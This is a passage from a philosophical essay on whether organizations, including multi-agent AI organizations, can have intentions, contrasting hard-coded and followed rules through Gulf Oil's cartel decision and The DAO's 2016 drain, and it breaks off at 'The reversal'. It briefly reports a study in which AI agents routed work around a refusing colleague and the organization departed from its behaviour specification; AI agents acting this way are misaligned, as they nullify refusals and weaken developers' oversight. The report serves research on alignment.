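# Hard-coded rules and followed rules as grounds for attributing intentions to AI organizations

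## What it is for an organization to intend, and how rules bind its members

A company tells its employees to get a manager's approval for any purchase above $500. An employee can ignore the instruction and pay with the company card anyway. Another company has built the same limit into its payment software, which blocks any payment above $500 that lacks an approval flag. Employees there can't ignore the limit, and some may not know it exists. The two companies' accounts could still look the same at the end of the year.

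The contrast between hard-coded and followed rules matters to a long-running dispute in philosophy over whether an organization can have intentions of its own, beyond those of the people in it. The American philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can, because its decision structure turns the acts of its members into decisions of the company. French was thinking of human members, who can break the structure's rules. Developers now also build organizations out of AI agents, using software frameworks that enforce some of the rules in code that no agent can disobey. This could make it easier or harder to say that such an organization intends anything, depending on what an intention is and what it takes for a rule to bind a member.

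### Intentions and group agents

In this debate, "intention" mostly means a state that settles what to do and then guides later conduct. Michael Bratman defended this idea in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) against philosophers who thought that an intention was only a combination of desires and beliefs. He pointed out that people make plans that settle matters in advance, sometimes between options that attract them equally. These plans then help them coordinate their own activities over time and with other people. Intentions are typically parts of such plans.

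Plans have to be consistent in a way that desires do not. Bratman could want to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, knowing he had no time for both, without being irrational, but it would be irrational to intend both. He called a set of intentions weakly consistent if they could all fit into one plan without internal contradiction, and strongly consistent if that plan could also fit with the agent's beliefs. The same test makes sense for a company. Two departments may both want the last $10,000 in the budget, but once the company has settled on spending it on servers, a second plan for the same money is a mistake in the company's planning.

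Bratman used a video game to show that doing something intentionally is slightly different from intending to do it. A player steers one missile with each hand toward two targets, knowing that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both. He tries for both anyway, since that raises his chance of hitting one, and he hits the first. He surely hits it intentionally, because he wanted to, tried to and succeeded through skill. But if that required an intention to hit the first target, he must equally have intended to hit the second, and his intentions would conflict with what he knew. Since his strategy was reasonable, Bratman concluded that a person who acts intentionally must intend something, but not always the thing he does. Likewise, the fact that a payment left the account does not by itself show which state of the organization settled that it should, or whether any did.

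A group agent is an organization that itself has goals and beliefs and acts on them. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, credits the philosopher Christian List with the most systematic recent defence of such agents. List defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both. He thinks suitably organized firms, courts and states meet this definition, and that agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware".

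French located a company's intentions in what he called its corporate internal decision structure, or CID structure, which has two elements. The first is a chart of roles, which fixes who holds which position and who answers to whom. The second is a set of recognition rules, which determine whether a decision counts as the company's own. These rules can concern procedure, such as whether enough directors voted, or fit with company policy, such as whether a purchase serves an aim the company has adopted. According to Fourie's summary, when the two elements work together, they subordinate and combine the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision, so that one can redescribe what the individuals did as something the corporation did.

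Fourie considers the strongest sustained objection to be from the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez. Velasquez argued that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation only carries out and shapes what they intend. In later work he distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which needs a conscious mind, from "as-if" intentionality, which people ascribe to a group by analogy or by legal declaration. If he is right, neither of the two companies described at the start has intentions, whatever form its spending limit takes. The case for attributing intentions to an organization of AI agents would be even weaker, because its members have no intrinsic intentions for the organization to carry out unless they are conscious.

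Bratman (2021), in *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions*, later extended his theory to institutions without supposing a group mind. He treated institutional intentions as the outputs of social rules of procedure. The members need not share the intention, and the institution need not have the dense web of other attitudes that a person has. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, explains that members regularly follow a procedure for resolving problems and endorse it as a standard. If the procedure favours an action, the institution counts as intending it. One of Bratman's examples is a medical supply company that intends to send supplies to a certain country. Some of its people want to relieve suffering, others are thinking of promises to donors or of legal requirements, and the company itself need not adopt any of these as its reason.

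Such an output counts as an intention because of how it affects what people do afterwards. As Roth (2023) explains in a review of Bratman's book on the subject, it leads people to secure the means and keeps them from pursuing conflicting goals, much as an intention does within one person. Roth doubts that this is enough, because in a person a state with that role sits among many other mental states and may count as an intention only because of them. Bratman can answer that an institution has this background too, spread over the attitudes of the participating individuals. That answer works fairly well for a company, but less well for an organization of AI agents, because it is disputed whether its members have attitudes at all.

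Brown objects that praise and blame depend on the reasons for which an institution acts, and that its procedure does not reveal those reasons. An oil company's procedure might yield the decision to reduce activity in a river delta "to safeguard birdlife", when the company is actually doing it to please green investors. Another company might adopt a green policy for good reasons that never appear in its procedure. Brown concludes that institutions need a more robust kind of agency than Bratman gives them. The objection does not count against the narrower claim that an institution can settle on a course of action.

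In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define an "AI organization" as a system in which several AI agents take on different roles, communicate with one another and work toward a common goal. Each agent is a large language model that receives its role through a prompt, the text it reads before it acts. The organizations they built included a consultancy, in which managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a software team, in which a project manager assigned tickets and programmers asked one another to approve their code. Both had a chart of roles. The consultancy also had something close to a recognition rule, because the proposal its communication director wrote was the consultancy's answer to the client. An AI organization under this definition need not be a group agent, since the common goal could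 belong entirely to the people who set the system up.

### Conforming to a rule and following it

The payment program and the obedient employee both keep to the $500 limit, but most people would hesitate to say that the program *follows* it. Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of the difference in a passage of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, reproduced in the course handout *Kant on the Will, Again* (2023). He wrote that everything in nature works in accordance with laws, but only a rational being can act in accordance with the *representation* of laws. A stone falls as the law of gravity describes without having any idea of gravity, while an employee who asks for approval because she knows of the limit acts from an idea of the rule.

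Conduct conforms to a rule when it fits the rule, for whatever reason. An employee who has never wanted anything that costs more than $500 conforms perfectly to a $500 spending limit. A person follows a rule when her conduct fits it partly because she understands it.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars saw that explaining what it is to grasp a rule threatens a regress. If following a rule means applying a statement of it, one must first understand the statement, which would mean following the rules of its language, and so on without end. Treating rule-following as mere conformity stops the regress, but then the speaker follows rules only in the sense that a stone does. Sellars answered with the idea of "pattern-governed behavior." Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes a 1974 passage in which Sellars describes behavior that shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened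 the tendency to produce it and extinguished the tendency to depart from it. Those who produce the behavior need not intend the pattern.

The blogger at Waggish finds the same idea in Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein argued that the wording of a rule cannot settle how to apply it, because any conduct fits the rule on some interpretation. For him, people follow a rule when they take part in a practice in which they are trained and corrected. The comparison is one blogger's reading of two difficult philosophers, but the middle category, pattern-governed behavior, is helpful. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement, so an AI agent that asks for approval before spending may be showing this kind of behavior, which would be more than the payment program does and perhaps less than the employee does.

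Kant also contrasted laws by which everything does happen with laws by which everything *ought* to happen. In the version of his text that Early Modern Texts publishes, the second kind allow for conditions under which what ought to happen does not. Kant nonetheless thought that one could follow a rule one could not have broken. The passage on the will goes on to describe a being whose reason infallibly determines what it chooses, and such a being would act from the idea of the law every time. Whether a rule that nobody can break should still be called a norm is a further question, which arises directly for The DAO, an organization whose rules ran as code.

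The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished social rules from merely regular behavior, as when most people in an office happen to go to lunch at noon. He thought that a social rule also requires what he called the internal point of view, in which people treat the pattern as a standard and use it to criticize themselves and others. If a $501 monitor turns up on the card statement, a colleague tells the employee that she should have asked first, and she apologizes or makes an excuse. Treating a rule as a standard is different from fearing the consequences of breaking it. In Hart's well-known example, a gunman can oblige his victim to hand over money, but the victim has no *obligation* to do so. Baurmann (2009), in *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?*, reads Hart as claiming that social and legal norms exist only where the internal point of view has spread among the members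 of the community.

It is debatable how many of an organization's members must uphold a rule. Bratman, as Roth reports, distinguished a kernel of people who share a policy of upholding the rule from a penumbra of more alienated people who go along with it for convenience or strategic reasons. An institution can run with many alienated members. Roth asks why, if so many members are merely coping with the institution, the theory should insist on a shared intention at its centre. His question is more pressing when the rule is written in code. A payment program that enforces a $500 limit needs no kernel among the staff, and if anybody upholds the limit as a standard, it may be a programmer who has never been a member of the company.

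### Rules that create powers

The spending limit regulates conduct that existed before it, since people bought things before there were spending limits. Other rules create something that would not exist without them. The philosopher John Searle called the first kind regulative and the second constitutive, and gave constitutive rules the general form "X counts as Y in context C." Moving a piece of wood can count as checkmate because of the rules of chess. Similarly, a finance manager's signature counts as the company's approval because a rule gives the role-holder, the person or AI agent in that position, the power to approve.

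Hart made a similar distinction in law between rules that impose duties and rules that confer powers, such as the power to make a will. Somebody who breaks a duty-imposing rule has done wrong, but a will made without the legally required witnesses is invalid, and the person who made it has usually done nothing wrong.

This matters a good deal for French's argument because recognition rules are constitutive: they determine what counts as a decision of the company. If too few directors vote, the company has made no decision, rather than one that breaks the rules. In that respect a rule on paper resembles a rule in code, and the two companies described at the start differ less than they seemed to. They still differ because people can treat an invalid decision as valid and ship the goods anyway, whereas software can check validity before anything moves. The same kind of rule underlies ratification,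 in which a role-holder with the necessary power makes a decision or an act the organization's own.

Shen and colleagues observed a consultancy of AI agents that lacked a rule of this kind. When an agent refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing it and passed their contributions to agents who were still taking part. Because no rule made a refusal count as a veto, the refusal had no effect on what the organization finally sent to the client. These lost refusals explain only part of the organization's departure from the developer's published behavior specification. With the model Opus 4.1, a single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the organization on a 1-to-7 scale of adherence to the specification, even though every member of the organization had the same training in it. The gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers left out every proposal in which the model had refused.

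### Hard-coded, sanctioned and prompted rules

Computer scientists who study normative multi-agent systems, in which rules govern several interacting programs, had terms for the two companies' methods long before language models. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) distinguishes regimentation, which makes violations impossible, from enforcement, which responds to detected violations. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) draws the same distinction and adds that regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy.

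A **hard-coded rule** is a rule that software enforces so that no member can act against it. It constrains only members, since whoever maintains the payment program can raise the limit to $5,000 in an afternoon.

A **sanctioned rule** is one that members can break, but violations are detected and have consequences. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) give a small example, written in their own programming language, in which two agents can disobey and the program specifies a consequence for each. An agent named alice has three seconds to reach a certain state. If she fails and there is no emergency, she incurs a fine. A second agent, bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine, and if he does not, he faces removal from the system.

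A **prompted rule** is written in the text an AI agent reads, and the agent may or may not follow it. "Get approval for purchases above $500" is a prompted rule if it appears in a purchasing agent's instructions and nothing else in the system depends on it. This is the closest counterpart to what the employee was told, except that she probably expects somebody to look at the card statement. A developer may write the same limit into both the prompt and the payment tool, in which case the agent can follow a rule that it could not have broken.

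Hard-coding has drawbacks, which is one reason older research often preferred sanctions. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, points out that hard-coding leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who exceeds the speed limit in an emergency. Hard-coding also assumes that somebody can build the barrier, and *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* notes that doing this for every action is often difficult or impossible.

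The barrier can also be inside the agent. Yan and colleagues describe a design called NoA, in which the agent represents the norms it has adopted and a filter removes every action that would violate one. In another design, BOID, a "socially responsible" agent always ranks its obligations above its desires. Such agents represent the rule and cannot depart from it, and in this limited respect they resemble Kant's infallible will.

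### Two theses about coded rules

The undermining thesis, one of two opposed theses about AI organizations, is that coding the rules removes the normative commitment that intention needs. An agent that intends to do something is under a demand to follow through, and if it drifts from the course it settled on, it has gone wrong by its own standards. An organization can be under such a demand only if somebody in it treats its procedures as standards. Hart calls this attitude the internal point of view, and Bratman's theory of institutions includes the same condition. A coded rule works just as well if no member treats it as a standard, but it then produces only a regularity, like that of a vending machine that never gives a drink for less than the price.

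The weak point in this argument is the inference from "code needs no endorsement" to "there is no endorsement". Members may endorse a limit that they also cannot exceed, just as people often support keeping a medicine cabinet locked even when they cannot open it themselves.

According to the strengthening thesis, coding the rules makes an organization's conduct depend more firmly on its structure. French grounded corporate intention in this structure, which he thought made a decision the company's own rather than any individual member's. If members can bypass the structure, Velasquez can still suspect that somebody merely used the company to carry out a private plan. Suppose one company has a limit written on paper, another has it built into its software, and both replace their entire staff overnight. The software limit would still hold the next morning, but the paper limit would survive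 only if the new staff learned it and took it seriously. If an intention is partly a state that reliably rules out conflicting courses of action, as Bratman holds, then code performs that function better than people do.

The difficulty is that the vending machine passes the same test. If conduct depends firmly on a structure, then the structure controls the conduct, but it takes a further argument to show that the structure is an intention. There is also the problem that a gate at $500 blocks some purchases but does not determine what the organization will buy or why, which is what we would expect an organization to have intentions about.

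Both theses are easier to judge against actual organizations. The cases that follow differ in whether the members are human beings or AI agents, and in how the rules bind them. The first is the case French had in mind, a company whose human directors could break any of its rules.

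## An oil company's board, whose members can break its rules

In his 1979 paper *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, French imagined three executives, X, Y and Z, deciding whether the Gulf Oil Corporation will join an international uranium cartel. Gulf did take part in such a cartel in the 1970s, but French invented the decision process. He wanted to know what could make it true that Gulf joined intentionally, beyond what X, Y and Z each did. He hoped to show that people could hold companies morally accountable, and he thought this was possible only if a company could act intentionally. He also concluded that companies are moral persons, but that is a much bigger claim, and one can accept corporate intentions without it.

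### From a pile of reports to a corporate reason

The executives start with a large stack of factual reports, contingency plans, departmental positions, financial estimates and legal opinions prepared by lower-level staff. Some of the staff may have had private reasons for what they wrote. For example, a manager in the mining division might favour the cartel because his division would grow. But every paper has passed through other people's hands on its way up the hierarchy, and French thought this dilutes the private reasons in it before X, Y and Z read it.

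The three then all vote yes. A procedural recognition rule determines whether their votes count as the company's decision. French described such rules as requiring people at certain levels to decide collectively and higher levels to ratify those decisions. Under the rule in his example, a unanimous vote by the holders of these three positions is the company's decision. The same event can therefore be described both as "X, Y and Z voted yes" and as "Gulf decided to join". The lecture slides *Corporate Moral Agency* give the general pattern as "Executive X's doing y" and "Corporation C's doing z".

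French took from the philosopher Donald Davidson the idea that the same act can be intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, but he does not intentionally kill Polonius, because he doesn't know that the man is Polonius. French added descriptions in which the subject is a company. The same vote could be described as X intentionally pleasing his boss and as Gulf intentionally limiting competition.

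The procedural rule shows that Gulf decided something but, as French acknowledged, not that Gulf did so for a reason. To show that Gulf had a reason, he relied on the policy recognition rule. He had in mind a general policy that lasts for years and can be found in the corporation's charter, annual reports and past conduct. One businessman he quoted called it the corporation's "basic belief." If joining the cartel fits Gulf's policy of increasing profits, French thought it proper to describe the joining as "caused by a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief." The desire would be for profit, and the belief would be that less competition brings more of it.

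Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. X, Y and Z each voted yes on joining the cartel.
2. If the holders of three particular positions vote unanimously for something, and it fits company policy, then, other things being equal, the company has decided to do it for its own reasons.
3. X, Y and Z hold those positions, and joining fits the policy of increasing profits.
4. So Gulf decided to join for its own reasons, which is to say intentionally.

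Critics objected that this only changes the way we talk. Axeman (1990), in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility*, called French's descriptions "merely metaphorical", because human members actually make the decisions on the company's behalf. She thought an intentional agent has to form a plan in its mind and carry it out with its body. She also thought French had no right to borrow from Davidson, who never suggested that an agent could be anything but a human being.

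That objection seems too harsh on the procedural part of the argument. The lecture slides compare the positions in a company to chess pieces and the recognition rules to the ways the pieces may move. "Gulf decided" can be literally true in the same way as "White won". But a chess game has no desires, so the comparison doesn't show that a desire and a belief caused Gulf's decision. The objection has more force against this harder step, because a decision can fit a policy that had no influence on it.

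French could answer that the policy had already influenced which proposals reached the executives, because the staff who wrote the reports were comparing options by how much money they would make and would have dropped any that was sure to lose money. That is a plausible account of how a company works, but nothing in the four steps guarantees it.

### Where the rules need followers

X, Y and Z can break any of Gulf's rules, but French's argument may not require them to follow any. They might only need to act in ways that fit the structure, whatever they think of it.

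French considered what happens if X votes yes for a private reason, such as a bribe. In French's view, Gulf's reason for joining is still to reduce competition and pay higher dividends. He thought the same would hold if one of the three executives had no reason at all for his vote. So X's vote has to conform to the procedure, but X does not have to care about the procedure or about Gulf.

To go further than French did, suppose all three executives toss coins in private, and all three coins come up in favour of the cartel. The vote is unanimous and the cartel still fits the policy, so the argument still implies that Gulf joined intentionally in order to raise profits. That is hard to believe, since Gulf would have stayed out if one coin had landed the other way. The problem is that the company's supposed reason has no connection to what the company did, even though the executives followed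 the voting procedure perfectly.

An executive who skips a required step raises a different problem. Suppose Z is sure how the vote will go, so he signs the cartel agreement and sends it the night before. Joining still fits Gulf's policy. But Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exercise Three* (2015) summarizes French as holding that an individual's act can count as the company's only if it relates directly to every element of the decision structure, including the policy and the recognition rule. By that test, Gulf has not yet joined the cartel, and Z had no power to send the agreement.

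If Z had instead skipped a required legal review and then voted with the others, whether Gulf had decided would depend on the kind of rule that requires the review. If the company can't make a valid decision without one, Gulf still hasn't decided. If the review is only a duty of the executives, Gulf has decided, though carelessly, and Z deserves a reprimand. Which kind of rule it is depends on how the people at Gulf treat it, since the physical facts of who signed what don't determine this.

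French borrowed the idea of a recognition rule from Hart's theory of law. Hart thought that a rule of recognition identifies what counts as law in a legal system, and that it exists only because judges and other officials use it and regard it as a shared standard. Ordinary citizens, by contrast, can obey the law out of habit or fear. At Gulf the officials would include the secretary who records the vote, the lawyers who won't release an unapproved agreement, and the managers who start work once the vote is in. If Z's letter goes out early, they withdraw it and tell him that he had no authority to send it. If nobody minded, and Gulf began to act as a member of the cartel, it would be odd to insist that Gulf had a unanimity rule.

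So French's argument depends on rule-following only in the second of the four steps, which requires the unanimity rule to be in force at Gulf. In a company of human beings, the rule is in force because enough people uphold it. The argument still works if the executives who vote under the rule are cynical.

Gulf's document system might instead enforce the rule, by releasing the agreement only after it has registered three yes votes. Z could not send the agreement early, and the lawyers would no longer have to watch him. The four steps would go through as before, and nothing else in French's argument depends on anyone's attitude to the rules. On his view, then, the company would have the same intentions if its procedure were coded.

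When the lawyers call back Z's letter, however, they treat it as a mistake, and software that only blocks letters does nothing comparable. If a fault in the program released the agreement after two votes, people at Gulf would presumably say that the company had not really decided, but to say this they would have to appeal to a unanimity rule that they uphold apart from the program.

The policy rule would be much harder to code than the procedural one. A program can count votes, but judging whether a cartel fits the "basic belief" of an oil company requires understanding the company. In an AI organization, an agent working from a prompt would probably make this judgment, while code handled the votes. On French's account, the procedure makes a decision the company's, but the policy makes it intentional, so developers can't easily hard-code the part that yields an intention. French could say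 that the fit between decision and policy is a fact that nobody has to judge, but a fit that nobody judges may be an accident, as it was with the coins.

Replacing X, Y and Z with AI agents makes even less difference to the argument. French wanted to protect the company's reason from its members' corruption, so he made their own reasons irrelevant. If an executive with no reason at all can cast a valid vote, it is hard to see why an AI agent couldn't. But private reasons might be diluted less on the way up the hierarchy. French assumed that people have different personal motives, so their biases tend to cancel out. In the consultancy that Shen and colleagues built, every agent had the same training. Five copies of one model that share a bias would pass a biased report up the hierarchy without correcting it.

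### A group that has to be rational

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit require the group as a whole to function as a rational agent, which can explain what is wrong with the coin-tossers. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit treats French's decision structure as broadly the same as what he and List call an organizational structure, but he sets conditions on what the structure has to achieve.

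An agent must have goals and representations, and it must be able to pursue those goals as circumstances vary. A simple robot qualifies if it scans a table for fallen bottles and cups, works out where they lie, and adjusts its movements to set each one upright, but a sunflower that turns with the sun is not flexible enough. People on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but they are not a group agent, because nothing about how they are organized determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff.

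Gulf is organized so that such questions often have answers. If the price of uranium fell, its staff would write new reports and its executives would vote again, even if all of them had been replaced. A board that decided by tossing coins would not respond to the price. The same condition resolves the problem that the vending machine posed for the strengthening thesis. By Pettit's standard, the machine is much closer to the sunflower than to the robot.

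In this theory, the robot is an agent even though it doesn't treat anything as a norm, so agency itself does not require norm-following. An organization's rules can be in people's heads or in software, so long as they keep its conduct in line with its goals and representations. Code could make a procedure more reliable, but it could also do harm. An instruction to join any cartel that promises higher prices would take Gulf into one that was about to collapse, whereas a director might have learned from the newspaper that the cartel was in trouble.

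Reliable procedures can also make a group irrational. Pettit shows this with three people who vote on two claims and on the conjunction of the two. Applied to Gulf, the votes might look like this:

| | Joining will raise profits | The legal risk is acceptable | Both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | No | No |
| Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each executive is consistent, but a majority accepts each claim, and a majority denies that both are true. No agent could sensibly act on that set of views. French's requirement of unanimity would avoid the contradiction, but then Gulf would have no view on any of the three questions. List and Pettit proved that the same problem can arise, under some further conditions, with almost any procedure that determines the group's view on each question only from the members' views on that question.

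Pettit's remedy is to treat each vote as provisional. The group checks the new vote against its earlier ones, and if they conflict, it finds the smallest set of votes that clash and discusses which of them to give up. Whatever it decides, it will end up with a view that most of its members voted against. This is one reason Pettit thinks a group can have a mind of its own.

A program that only counted votes would leave the contradiction in place. Developers could also code a check for contradictions, which programs are good at finding, but the votes do not determine which one to give up. Developers might hard-code a tie-breaker, such as always dropping the most recent vote. If the executives voted in the order of the table, they would drop the denial that both claims are true, and Gulf would join the cartel. If they began with the question about both claims and voted on the legal risk last,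 they would drop the finding that the risk is acceptable, and Gulf would stay out. Gulf would be consistent either way, but its decision would depend on who wrote the agenda. In an AI organization, agents could discuss which vote to drop while code ran the check, which is closer to what Pettit recommends.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argued that companies and AI systems can both be non-human agents with goals and can both affect the social world. Both therefore raise the question of whether responsibility for their actions always lies with humans. He tentatively concluded that some AI systems, like some companies, might qualify as responsible agents themselves.

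An AI organization is a group whose members are AI systems, so both sides of the parallel apply to it. The functional conditions apply separately to each agent and to the whole, and one may meet them when the other doesn't. Three capable agents could produce the contradiction in the table by voting. Several agents too simple to have many beliefs, if any, could still form a coherent whole if somebody designed their procedures well.

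### Going along with the company

Pettit also requires the members of a human group to acquiesce intentionally in its guidance, which means that they play the parts the organization gives them and accept that others play theirs. This requirement is much weaker than Hart's internal point of view. Pettit counts an effect as intentional, in a weak sense, if the person foresees it and goes ahead anyway. A mountain climber who knows the dangers intentionally risks his health in this sense, though he has no wish to. In the same way, an executive who cares only about his salary acquiesces if he knows that his vote helps Gulf to decide. The bribed X easily meets the requirement, but a clerk who was tricked into registering a vote and had no idea what the button did would not.

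Acquiescence need not be voluntary either. Pettit's example is a worker who takes a job because her only alternative is starvation. She may hate the work, but she still knowingly does her part.

The distinction also applies to the real Gulf. Time's *Energy*, a magazine report on the lawsuits that followed, describes a dispute over whether the company joined the cartel willingly or, as Gulf protested, the Canadian government forced it in. Even if Gulf was telling the truth, the pressure would show only that it joined involuntarily, and it could still have joined intentionally.

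The requirement, as Pettit explains it, comes from what human members are like and isn't part of what it takes to be an agent, which matters a lot for AI members. He contrasts human groups with ant colonies and beehives, which pursue goals as a single organism would, although each ant or bee is an agent in its own right. The insects do their parts more or less mechanically. Pettit thinks human beings can't make up a group agent that way, because we regard whatever we do for a group as our own action rather than a reflex, and one we may have to justify or excuse.

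An AI organization could therefore lack acquiescent members and still be an agent in the way a hive is. If its members are more like employees than bees, one would have to ask what they know. An agent whose entire prompt is "rate this document from 1 to 5" cannot foresee that it is helping a company decide about uranium. An agent whose prompt describes the organization and its own role in it at least has the relevant information. Whether it foresees anything in Pettit's sense is disputable, but developers control whether it has that information.

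A hard-coded rule changes how human members can acquiesce in a group's conduct. The worker who faces starvation still acts when she turns up for work, but when the document system stops Z from sending the letter, Z doesn't act at all. He has to acquiesce in some other way, by voting, by staying at Gulf, or by leaving the software alone when he could ask somebody to change it, and he can do so only if he knows that the rule exists. Pettit assumes that no device recruits people into a group's conduct "behind our backs", but hidden code could do that. If a program assembled corporate decisions from what employees typed for other purposes, they would be contributing without knowing it, as bees do.

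Code could also fill part of the role that Pettit gives to a group's voice, which is whatever has the authority to settle the group's goals and beliefs, whether one spokesperson or a procedure the members have set up. The voice can leave day-to-day adjustments to standard routines and step in if something goes wrong. Hard-coded rules could serve as the routines, but then it matters who can step in. Pettit concedes that a group under a single dictator may really be one individual whose powers other people extend. Similarly, if an orchestrator, the program that decides which agent acts next, merely relays its developer's wishes, the AI agents may only be extending the developer's powers.

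When the voice announces that Gulf intends to join the cartel, the announcement creates that intention rather than reporting it, provided the members go along. Gulf therefore could not later excuse itself by claiming to have misread its own mind, as a person sometimes can. A group with enough to gain from being reliable can also give up the excuse that it has changed its mind, which Pettit calls pledging an intention. Code that had already locked up Gulf's payment to the cartel might reassure the other producers more than a pledge would, since they would not have to rely on Gulf's interest in its reputation. The payment would also depend less on Gulf having a standing intention to make it.

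### Intentions that belong to the role-holders

In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig rejects the common view that a corporation is an agent that exists apart from the people who successively fill its positions. On his deflationary account of corporate talk, we can still truthfully say that Gulf intended something, without the company itself having a mind or an intention.

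The explanation rests on what he calls a status role. A banknote serves as money because people collectively accept that it does, without the note having to do anything. A finance director also has her function because people accept it, but she carries it out partly by acting intentionally in the role. "Gulf intentionally joined the cartel" would then mean roughly that certain people, in roles with the accepted power to do so, intentionally did things that count as Gulf's joining. On this reading, French's redescription reveals no additional intention.

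Ludwig and French disagree most clearly if somebody has bribed all three executives. For French, Gulf still joined the cartel to reduce competition, although none of the people who voted had that reason. On a view like Ludwig's, it would be more natural to say that three people took Gulf into the cartel for money and that the talk of competition was a cover story. That seems the better description when everybody on the board was corrupt. If only one executive was bribed and there were many honest reports about profits, French's description is more attractive, but Ludwig can accommodate it, because many role-holders did want to reduce competition.

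On Ludwig's view, if Gulf's rules became code, a program that intends nothing could have a function, as a banknote or a locked door does, but it could not occupy a status role. When the document system releases the agreement, the relevant intentions are those of the executives who voted and the people who installed the system for this purpose. If everybody at Gulf left and the software kept paying the cartel, French could point out that the structure was still intact, but for Ludwig there would be nobody left whose intentions could be Gulf's.

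An organization of AI agents can have intentions only if the agents can act intentionally in a role. If they can, the organization's intentions reduce to theirs, just as Gulf's reduce to those of its executives. If they can't, clever procedures won't make up for it, though they might on List and Pettit's view, and the only intentions are those of the people who built or use the organization. The agents might not have to accept their own roles. In the consultancy of AI agents, it could be enough for the human client to treat the communication director's proposal as the consultancy's answer. But a client's acceptance can give an AI agent only the kind of standing that a banknote has. The agent would also have to mean something by the proposal it sent in order to fill the role of a director.

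## The DAO, an organization whose rules ran as code

The DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization") had nobody like the lawyers at Gulf, who could call back a letter that Z had sent too early. It was an investment fund of 2016 whose members were human but whose rules were a computer program. The program ran on Ethereum, a blockchain with a currency called ether. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Ethereum's ledger can also store programs, called smart contracts, which hold ether and pay it out under conditions written in their code. The DAO was a smart contract and had no directors or employees. Since its members were people, like Gulf's executives, it is a good case for seeing what difference coding the rules makes.

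### How the fund was meant to work

People joined by sending ether to the program in exchange for tokens. According to the DAO Wiki, a handbook for members, this creation period lasted 28 days and ended on 28 May 2016. The program then held about 11.7 million ether, which the wiki valued at roughly $162 million in June. Etherscan, a site that displays blockchain records, lists about 1.15 billion tokens. Dollar values for the fund differ because the price of ether moved quickly, and Finextra's *DAO hack sparks crypto-currency panic* gives a figure of about $134 million.

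The DAO Wiki explains that a DAO is "purely software" and cannot make a product or sweep a street, so it needs people, called contractors, to do the work. A contractor submitted a proposal in plain English, together with a smart contract that defined what he would deliver. Token holders debated the proposal on forums and then voted in proportion to their tokens. If more votes were for than against and turnout reached a quorum, the program paid the contractor, and no treasurer had to approve the payment or could stop it. The source code set the quorum at a fifth of all tokens for the smallest requests, rising to just over half for a request for all the fund's ether.

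Even The DAO relied on human judgment at one step. Code counted the votes, but before the program could pay anyone, a group of "curators" chosen by the fund's creators had to judge the recipient suitable and add them to an approved list.

The fund's published terms, headed "Explanation of Terms and Disclaimer", gave the code priority over every description of it, including the one in the terms. Slock.it, the German company that had written the standard code for such funds, did the same when it offered The DAO a security service. It explained the offer in English only for convenience. The DAO would accept the offer only by voting for the smart contract, whose code would contain all of the terms. Hinkes (2021), a law review article on these organizations, calls this arrangement "code deference".

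On 25 July 2017, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a report concluding that The DAO's tokens were securities, a legal category that includes company shares. According to the SEC's announcement (2017), whether something is a security depends on the economic realities of the transaction, regardless of the technology or terminology used. The SEC treated The DAO itself as the issuer of the tokens. It also noted that the fund had not yet paid for any projects when someone attacked it.

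### The drain

The attacker used a function called "split". Its purpose was to protect minorities: a member who disliked where the fund was going could leave and take her share of the ether to a new "child DAO". The program handled a split in roughly this order:

1. It looked up how many tokens the leaving member had and sent the matching amount of ether to the child DAO.
2. It paid the member any rewards she was owed. If the member's address was itself a program, the payment set that program running.
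3. It cancelled her tokens.

The attacker wrote a program that responded to step 2 by asking for another split. The first split had not yet reached step 3, so the tokens were still on record, and the fund sent the same share again. It was as if a bank teller handed over cash before writing down the withdrawal, and the customer asked for it again each time the teller reached for his pen. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described the method in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) on 17 June, while the attack was still going on. He added that Ethereum itself was safe and that the problem was specific to The DAO.

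The security company WithSecure (2016) reports that the developers already knew of this kind of flaw. On 12 June Stephan Tual, one of the fund's creators, had written that a similar project had the bug but that The DAO was not at risk. Five days later the attacker took 3.6 million ether. WithSecure calls this a third of the fund, and it is about 31% of the balance on the wiki. WithSecure values the loss at about $53 million, but Finextra reported that news of the attack had pushed ether down from $21 to $15 within hours. At the earlier price the loss was closer to $76 million.

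The attacker could not withdraw the ether for about 27 days, because a child DAO had its own creation period. Meanwhile, a group of well-meaning hackers emptied the rest of the fund into a "Whitehat DAO" to keep it safe. The code did not distinguish this rescue from the theft. According to the blog Hacking Distributed (2016), the hackers used the same exploit as the attacker, on funds originally worth around $100 million.

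### The reversal

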